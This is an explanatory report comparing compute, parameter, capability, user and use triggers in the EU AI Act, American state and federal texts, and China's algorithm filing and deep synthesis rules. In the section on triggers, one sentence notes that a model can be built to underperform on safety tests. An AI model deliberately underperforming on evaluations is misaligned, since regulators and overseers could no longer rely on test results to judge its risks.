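# Compute and model-scale criteria in Chinese AI regulation and scholars' draft AI laws

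## How AI models are measured and how Chinese AI rules are made

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually single out some systems for duties such as running safety tests, reporting to a regulator or getting a permit. The fact that makes a legal duty apply is called a trigger. A compute threshold is a trigger set at a certain amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union has one at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the United States had one at 10^26 until President Trump revoked the order that contained it.

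China has no general AI law. Since 2022, its regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online services, have issued narrower rules. Most duties under these rules depend on what a service does and whom it can influence. None of the main rules in force sets a figure for training compute. Two texts from 2024, a safety framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee and a draft law by a group of legal scholars, name computing power as a criterion but do not specify a number.

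### Five possible triggers

Drafters of AI rules have five main criteria to choose from. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the model and the usual measure of its size. Tested capability is what the model can do when tested, either with a standard set of questions or by an expert trying to get dangerous help from it. The number of users measures a service's reach; the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The type of use is what people use the system for, such as screening job applicants or recommending news.

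Heim and Koessler (2024), both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compared these and several other measures for general-purpose models in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They based their ranking on their reading of the literature and call it a first pass.

| Trigger | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High |
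| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Tested capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High |
| Type of use | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium |

Developers gain little by cutting computation to stay below a threshold, because with the same methods, less computation usually produces a weaker model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the compute figure without seeing the model's design. Test results track danger more closely, but a developer can pick favorable tests or build a model that underperforms on them, and a test that finds no dangerous skill does not prove that the model lacks that skill.

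Compute is an imperfect measure of risk because it is only indirectly linked to harm. More computation tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to come with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that all three links are loose. Computation after training loosens them further, since a model often does better when it works longer on each question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), repeated sampling or longer reasoning during use might yield a capability that would otherwise require a hundred times as much training compute.

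Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They also hold that most AI duties should not depend on compute at all, because harms such as biased hiring arise from how people apply a system. So the choice of trigger is partly a choice of which harm the law is meant to prevent. A regulator worried that a model could help build weapons has reason to look at the training run, but would learn rather little from it about what millions of people read and what that may lead them to do.

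### Counting the operations

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

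For an ordinary language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate: the parameters, P, and the training tokens, D, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token the model first makes a prediction. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, or four operations per parameter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre whose authors include Heim, add the two passes together and arrive at:

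C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a figure about 6% below a fuller count.

Here P is the number of parameters used for each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for any one token, so a model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, would need the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule based on total parameters would treat it as ten times larger. Compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give an example with two unnamed models. The one with 600 million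 parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while the one with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10^22.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% of it, would complete the 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a little over 17 days. Erben and colleagues put the usual share at between 20% and 60%. An outsider who knew only the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they ran could therefore only estimate this run at between 3 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%.

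A larger uncertainty is which compute to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. Heim and Koessler recommended the same limit for regulation in 2024 because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. EU rules cover more of the compute. For example, if a developer generates 100 artificial training samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The case for the narrower count has since weakened. In 2025, Erben and colleagues found that pre-training compute had become less closely linked to capability as developers put more work into later stages of training and into reasoning at the time of use. If a legal text refers to compute without defining it, whoever applies the text must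 decide what to count.

### When each fact becomes known

A model's parameter count and training compute follow from design decisions, so a developer knows them roughly before training begins. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute estimate is very uncertain three to twelve months ahead, while the company is still planning its infrastructure. It becomes reliable when the company commits its chips to the run, from two weeks to a few days before the start. The exact total is known when training ends, typically two to six months after it starts. A regulator who relies on compute can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, before the model exists. This timetable assumes a single run with a clear start, so it does not fit a developer who keeps updating the same model.

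Capability, by contrast, can be tested only once a model exists. Experts disagree widely over capability forecasts, so a capability trigger works only once training has started to produce a model, and fully only when training is over, which can still be before release. User numbers normally come after release, although a company that adds a model to an app with an existing audience can estimate them fairly well in advance. A developer usually knows a model's intended use before release but learns its actual uses afterwards, and may never learn them if anyone can download the model.

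Anyone who downloads a published model can count its parameters, but outsiders have to estimate the compute used to train it or rely on the developer's figure. This is relevant to China, where many developers publish their models. In *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of policy up to May 2026, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted 15 organisations based in China that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States. The count excludes models that developers keep private, as leading American companies mostly do.

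### The ranks of Chinese texts

Chinese texts on AI range from binding statutes to proposals with no official standing, and foreign readers do not always distinguish between them. For example, Heim and Koessler list "an early draft" of a Chinese AI law alongside the European and American thresholds as evidence that regulation worldwide increasingly relies on compute. Academics wrote that draft, and no Chinese authority has enacted it.

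The National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which rank just below the constitution. Administrative regulations rank next. The State Council, the central government's cabinet, issues these, including its regulations on network data security, which took effect in January 2025.

Ministries and other central bodies issue departmental rules, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules. Under the Legislation Law, which governs who may make which rules, a department needs a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order before it may add to the duties of citizens and companies. Where no law or regulation covers a matter, the only penalties its rules may set are warnings, public criticism and limited fines. When Chinese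 courts review official acts, they must apply laws and State Council regulations but treat departmental rules only as a reference.

Local legislatures can also adopt AI regulations, as Shenzhen and Shanghai both did in 2022 to promote the industry. Jernite and colleagues point out that a local regulation is invalid if it contradicts a national law or State Council regulation, though they go a little far in describing regulatory authority in China as fully centralised.

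National standards are separate from this hierarchy. Mandatory standards bind everyone within their scope, while recommended standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes compliance a condition of something else. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, prepares many of the standards relevant to AI. It also publishes technical documents and frameworks, which rank below standards and are formally only guidance. They gain practical force when officials use them as a checklist for deciding whether a company has met a vaguer duty in a binding rule, so a number in a technical document can matter more to a developer than the document's rank suggests.

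Scholars write their draft AI laws as complete statutes, with numbered articles and penalties, to influence a future law. The drafts have no legal force. They are better evidence of what Chinese legal experts consider workable than of what the government intends.

### Filing, registration and licensing

Chinese rules also differ in what a company must do once a trigger applies, and three of the terms are easy to confuse in translation.

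Licensing (许可) is the heaviest burden, since the activity is unlawful until an authority has examined and approved an application. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, licences are created mainly by laws and State Council regulations. Local regulations can create them to a limited extent, but a department cannot do so through its own measures. This probably helps explain why the CAC has built its AI rules around filing.

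Filing (备案) means submitting prescribed information to a regulator, which records it and issues a number. In principle the regulator is not granting permission, but in practice officials may ask for test results, demand changes and withhold the number until they are satisfied. If a company cannot safely launch without the number, filing comes close to licensing.

In Chinese AI regulation, registration (登记) is lighter than filing. It applies to a service that runs on a model another company has already filed, and the local CAC office records the service without repeating the whole assessment of the model. Elsewhere in Chinese law, registration can be stricter. Registering a new company, for example, falls under the Administrative Licensing Law. It is therefore better to judge a requirement by whether the authority can refuse and whether the company may start before it has an answer.

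Five questions put the European, American and Chinese texts on a common footing:

- What is the trigger: compute, parameters, capability, users, use, or some mixture of them?
- Does the text fix a number, or only name the quantity?
- Who decides whether a model or service meets the test: the company by its own count, a regulator, or a panel of experts?
- At what stage does the test apply: before training, before release, or once people are using the service?
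- What duty follows, from a simple notice to a licence that the authority may refuse?

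## The European and American FLOP thresholds

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed compute threshold now in force. The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Any company that places such a model on the EU market (a "provider") must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

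These duties apply wherever the provider is based. A Chinese developer that offers a model commercially in the EU, even as a free download, therefore has to compare its training compute with the EU thresholds. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

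Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters crosses that threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens.

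A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would legally count as a model with systemic risk if it matched the most advanced models, but in practice its developer would not have to notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), original developers currently have to notify only when a model crosses the compute threshold. A separate test applies to companies that modify a high-impact model.

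Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities at the time the law took effect, and calls 10^25 FLOP an initial threshold. The broad European definition of training compute also comes from this recital.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects companies to estimate total compute before starting a large training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it was estimated. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

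The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, from the start of the large pre-training run until people stop using it. Each further round of training adds to one running total, so the approach also covers developers who keep updating a model and never clearly finish training it.

A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission looks for actual or forecast test results, and advises providers to add details such as the architecture, parameter count and training methods. It will not accept that safety measures have removed the risk, because it counts such measures among the law's requirements for systemic-risk models.

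The duties continue while the Commission considers a provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so a model that could not have won an exemption in 2024 might win one in 2026.

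The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
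- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end users.

The Annex lists compute, parameters, capability and user numbers, but gives a figure only for business users. It assigns no weights, and designation depends on the Commission's overall assessment. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But if a provider crossed 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, the duties apply from the moment of crossing, and the Commission may also fine the provider.

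### The lower figure for general-purpose models

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their generality, without a numerical threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

The Commission derived its threshold of 10^23 FLOP from Recital 98 of the AI Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. It chose compute because compute combines model size and amount of training data in a single number. Training a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP.

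The consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups and were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

A model can meet both parts of the criterion without being general-purpose. For example, a model that only transcribes speech can take 10^24 FLOP to train and generate text, but the Commission would not regard it as general-purpose because it performs a narrow task. A chess model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion, since it generates no language or pictures. A model below the compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding,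 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. They left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

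Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a press report of an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and the systemic-risk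 criteria among the work it had put off.

Changing the threshold would not require a new law. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep pace with the state of the art. The Commission has mentioned a different value and additional thresholds as possibilities.

### American thresholds

American compute thresholds appear in various federal and state texts with different purposes. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critical survey by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes the main ones.

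| Text | Compute test | Other tests | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | None for the model | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Treasury rule on outbound investment (2024) | Over 10^25, or over 10^24 for mainly biological data; a lower tier begins above 10^23 | Link to a Chinese developer | Ban on certain investments in the upper tier, notification in the lower | In effect since January 2025 |
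| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Safety and transparency duties | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million; also covers models distilled from such a model | Safety and reporting duties | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first legal text to use a compute threshold for AI models. Companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned training above the threshold and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. The threshold covered both integer and floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid it by changing the number format. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty to report, whatever they trained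 on them.

According to Heim, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP by April 2024. The order's drafters intended its figures to apply only until the government defined better technical conditions.

The Treasury rule applies a compute test to Chinese models, but the duty falls on American investors. They need to know how much compute a Chinese developer has used, or plans to use, before deciding whether a transaction is lawful. The rule aims to keep American money out of sensitive Chinese technology and does not regulate the safety of the models. Its threshold for general models is ten times lower than the executive order's, and its threshold for biological models is ten times higher.

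California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one that was trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations, is designed for generality of output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. All frontier developers have some duties, and those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a company-wide safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue test exempts small firms from these additional duties, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains very large models and has little revenue.

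California does not let developers rebut the classification, as the EU does, and its officials cannot designate a model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk and might need further legislation. The California Department of Technology must assess the definition by 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same figure, SB 1047, in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as large ones.

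New York's act combines a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a cost threshold of $100 million. Heim's essay prices an Nvidia H100 chip at $1.80 an hour. If the chip reaches 40% of a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million and 10^26 about $125 million, so a model just over the compute threshold also meets the cost threshold. If prices fell by a third, the same run would cost about $83 million and the model would no longer qualify, although it would be just as capable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's, so the version that takes effect may not keep these thresholds.

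Other states base their rules on how a system is used. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, defines a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's education, job, loan, healthcare, housing or similar matters. A small model that screens tenants would be covered there but fall far below the thresholds in California or New York.

### Why legislators chose compute

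Compute is known early, hard to evade and linked to capability. It also tracks the cost of training, which is a political advantage. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold covers a few wealthy companies but not university groups and start-ups. That protection weakens as chips become cheaper. Heim noted in 2024 that spending on frontier models was growing faster than prices were falling, which for the time being kept the largest runs too expensive for smaller developers.

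Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute grows, but they predict particular skills poorly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored almost nothing on an arithmetic test, and that performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Some researchers argue that such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until the model gets whole answers right. The article replies that whole answers are often what matters, as in whether a car crashes. Either way, legislators cannot tell from a scaling curve at what point a dangerous skill will appear, and the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 remains a matter of judgement. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn observe that neither the EU nor the American regulators explained their figure in any detail.

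### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that algorithms keep improving, so developers can get the same performance from less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 16 in three years. A capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

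Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also cite new designs, including Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed similarly to standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. But Griffin was a small research model, and its results do not show that the same saving is possible at 10^25 FLOP.

Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold as algorithms become more efficient depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall, while one meant to single out the most advanced models of the day has to rise, because developers increase their spending as well as improving their algorithms. The AI Act takes the second approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models. Raising the European threshold would put fewer models under scrutiny, but it would also exempt some that are more capable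 than any available when negotiators settled on 10^25.

That result may be acceptable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that overseeing the first models to gain a dangerous skill gives developers and governments time to understand it and prepare defences before cheaper models acquire it. This argument is weaker if cheaper models follow quickly or if the preparation does not happen. Article 51 also lists better hardware as a reason to update the threshold. Heim considers this misplaced, because a faster chip makes 10^25 operations cheaper without changing what they can produce.

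Distillation is harder to address with a compute threshold alone. A developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model and can obtain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The New York act as signed explicitly covers distilled models; SB 53 does not. The European definition counts at least some of the computation used to generate training data, and the Commission can designate a distilled model that stays below the threshold. Each remedy loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a criterion. For example, an official applying the New York provision has to establish which model's outputs went into the training data, which can't be determined from a count of operations.

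Neither California's count nor the EU's includes the compute used for inference when people run a model after its release. *Beyond Training* suggests that longer reasoning at inference might replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. If so, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26.

Adding inference compute to a threshold would not be straightforward. A popular model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that total mostly reflects how many people use the model. Compute per question is more closely related to capability, but users can vary it and nobody knows it before training. Testing the model with ample reasoning time would be more informative, and Annex XIII allows the Commission to rely on such results.

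Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also warn that developers may stop training just below a threshold and release models that are more error-prone and biased than necessary. Undertraining matters little for the risk of weapons or cyberattacks, since it usually makes a model less dangerous, but it can harm job applicants if the model assesses them badly.

The general reply to these objections is that compute should serve only as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* makes this argument and adds a procedure for updating the threshold. The EU comes closest to such a filter, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Even there, the full duties begin when a model crosses the threshold, before anyone has examined it. Executive Order 14110 was a filter in a simpler sense, since it required little more than reporting. This reply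 fits California's law less well, because the threshold is part of the legal definition, although the law's duties are lighter than the EU's.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that a regulator needs some clear line, because a test based on several qualitative factors would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. They propose no alternative to compute.

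## China's algorithm filing rules of 2022 and 2023

China requires many online services to file their algorithms with the CAC, regardless of model size. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning they can shape public opinion or move people to act. Regulators wrote this test for online news and later applied it to recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content with almost no change in wording.

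### The origin of the public-opinion test

An early version of this criterion appeared in CAC rules for online news that took effect in December 2017. The level of a security assessment depended on a new technology's "news and public opinion nature and social mobilization capacity", according to a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy (*Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications*, 2017). A news company had to assess a new function itself and then ask the CAC or one of its provincial offices to assess it again, which could take 45 working days.

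The CAC extended the test beyond news in its 2018 provisions on security assessment, which took effect on 30 November that year. The provisions define the phrase mainly by examples, which in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) include forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). The definition also covers any other service that gives people a channel for voicing their opinions or has "the capacity to incite the public to engage in specific activities".

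"Incite" makes the second part sound as if it is about unrest. The research group China Media Project translates the same words (发动社会公众从事特定活动) more neutrally, as the capacity "to engage social participation in particular activities". Under that translation, a site that recruits volunteers could qualify as easily as one that spreads calls to protest.

A company must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service or adds such a function to an existing one. It must also do so if:

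- new technology causes a major change in the service's public opinion properties or mobilisation capacity;
- a marked increase in users causes such a change;
- harmful information has spread and the existing safeguards can't reliably contain it;
- the local CAC office or police request an assessment in writing.

The provisions give no number for the increase in users. They also mention changes in "basic resource allocation" (基础资源配置), which could plausibly include servers and processing power. This is the closest they come to a compute criterion, but a company that doubled its computing power would have to reassess its service only if the change greatly altered the service's influence on the public.

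The assessment covers the company's control over its users and content, including whether the company has enough staff to check content, verifies users' identities, keeps logs, can prevent "the risk of losing control over social mobilization" and can assist the police and national security agencies. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. For a launch or a change of technology, it must submit the report before going online, and in the other cases it has 30 working days.

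### The grading factors in the 2022 rules

The Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, which the CAC issued with three other central bodies, took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, search and filter, or make dispatching decisions, such as which driver gets an order. Many of the duties apply to every provider. Users must be able to switch off recommendations, for example, and a shop may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Only providers that meet the public-opinion test must also file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment.

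Article 23 instructs regulators to set up "graded and categorized" management of providers (分级分类管理), under which supervision varies with the level and kind of risk. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), it lists these factors:

- the service's public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity;
- the categories of content;
- the scale of users;
- the importance of the data that the algorithm handles;
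- the degree of interference in users' activities.

The list of factors in Article 23 does not include training compute, parameter count or tested capability. The scale of users is the only listed factor that is easy to quantify, and the article gives no figure for it, although later Chinese rules on human-like AI services do set user figures. The list ends with "etc." (等), so regulators could add compute without amending the article, but nothing in the text suggests that they intended to.

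The factors also have no direct effect on who must file. Article 24 requires any provider that meets the public-opinion test to file, and Article 23 sets no grades or weights that would change this duty. The provider of a recommendation model trained with 10^22 FLOP would therefore have to file if the model ranked posts on a social network. A company that used a model trained with 10^26 FLOP only in its own laboratory to design materials would not have to file, because it would not be providing an internet information service.

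### Deep synthesis and a trigger based on function

The Deep Synthesis Provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. "Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the regulators' term for using deep learning and similar methods to generate or edit text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. It covers face-swapping, voice imitation and question-and-answer chatbots.

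Article 19 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) applies the public-opinion test to providers of these services. The English copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, leaves out which filing procedure they must follow. The translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital laws, includes the missing reference to the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions.

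The filing duty also applies to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. A firm that sells a voice-cloning system to app developers may have to file even if it has no public users. Under Article 19, these firms must follow the rule for providers by analogy, which leaves unclear whose influence on the public counts. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the duty covers only supporters that themselves meet the public-opinion test.

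Article 15 also says that providers and supporters must carry out a security assessment of any tool that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or that can generate other content that might involve national security, the nation's image or the public interest. This duty applies regardless of the tool's influence on opinion. A face-swapping tool needs the assessment even if its model is small and it has few users.

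### How a company files an algorithm

The CAC opened its online filing system on the day the 2022 rules took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two stages. The company first submits information about itself. Once officials approve this, it enters the basic details of the algorithm and either the products that use it or, if the company is a technical supporter, how it supplies the technology.

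The company uploads four documents:

- a signed commitment;
- a description of how it fulfils its responsibility for algorithm security;
- a self-assessment of the algorithm's security;
- the text that it proposes to publish.

Article 24 also requires the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application and the type of algorithm. Neither the article nor the guide's list includes training compute or parameter count, though a self-assessment might describe the model.

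A provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must issue a filing number within 30 working days of receiving them. If they are incomplete, it must explain the refusal within the same period. A company could thus run a service lawfully for about eight weeks before it had a number. Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal in Article 25. Officials have more control through separate powers to assess an algorithm and order corrections. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, they can also tell a company to stop registering users or to suspend a service if they find larger security risks.

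The regulator publishes each filing, and the company must show the filing number on its website or app with a link to the published information. According to the Guangzhou guide, that information covers the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, where the company uses it and for what purpose. The company has 10 working days to update a filing after a change and 20 working days to cancel it after ending the service.

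The CAC published its first list of filed algorithms on 12 August 2022. It contained 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a guide by 王 and 杨 from the law firm Guantao, reports that by August 2024 the lists held 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms and 448 others, or 2,367 in total. The total has presumably grown since, as the filing requirement still applies.

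Most of the deep synthesis filings were for generating text, and service providers outnumbered technical supporters by about three to one. Personalised recommendation was the most common type among the other filings. These are counts of algorithms, and a company can file several, so they do not show how many separate models the filings cover or how large the models are.

### App stores and penalties

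The right to file after launch has little practical value for many apps because they rely on app stores. The Deep Synthesis Provisions make app stores responsible for checking security assessments and filings. 王 and 杨 found that the stores run by Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Tencent accepted apps with deep synthesis or generative AI only after the developer had completed an algorithm filing.

App stores may also ask for more than the rules do. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. 王 and 杨 identify the store as Apple's. The store referred developers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions and told them that they lacked the necessary licences, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The provisions require filing and assessment but create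 no new licence.

The official penalties for failing to file under the 2022 rules are small. Regulators first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they must suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about 14,000 US dollars. In July 2024, Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, announced that it would pay companies up to 200,000 yuan for completing a filing, twice the maximum fine. Most developers probably worry more about losing access to an app store than about the fine. Officials do enforce the duty to file. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm's review of 2025, found that local penalties in AI cases mainly concerned content safety and failures to file or register.

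### Who decides what the phrase means

A company must judge for itself whether it meets the public-opinion test, since the duty to file applies even without a notice from the regulator. The CAC and the three other bodies that issued the 2022 rules have the authority to interpret them. Local officials also influence what the rules mean, because the 2018 provisions let the local CAC office or police require an assessment in writing.

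Lawyers advise companies to assume that the test covers them. 王 and 杨 say that regulators interpret it broadly and that any service offering information to the public might meet it. The Guangzhou guide omits the test from its account of algorithm filing and says that any organisation using recommendation algorithms to provide internet information to users in China must file. A reviewer's comment left in the published file quotes the narrower wording of Article 24. Local guides cannot widen national rules, but a cautious company in Guangzhou would probably follow this one.

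In practice, whether a provider must file its algorithm usually depends mainly on whether the public can use the service. The requirement clearly covers video apps and public chatbots, but it is less clear whether it covers software that only other businesses use, or a shop that recommends shoes by algorithm and has nowhere for customers to comment.

### Is the test too vague?

Developers can compare their training compute with the EU's threshold, but they have no similar figure for judging whether a service can mobilise people. The 2018 and 2022 provisions name no exempt services and give companies no procedure for finding out in advance whether the test applies to them. A company that wrongly decides not to file can lose its place in an app store, while filing unnecessarily takes time that a small firm may not have. The wording also lets officials choose which doubtful cases to pursue.

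DigiChina's foreword to the 2018 provisions defends the CAC's approach by describing the regulator as concerned with outcomes rather than processes, so that officials can compare how companies solve similar problems and revise the rules accordingly. This is a good reason to let companies choose their own safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave it unclear which companies need them.

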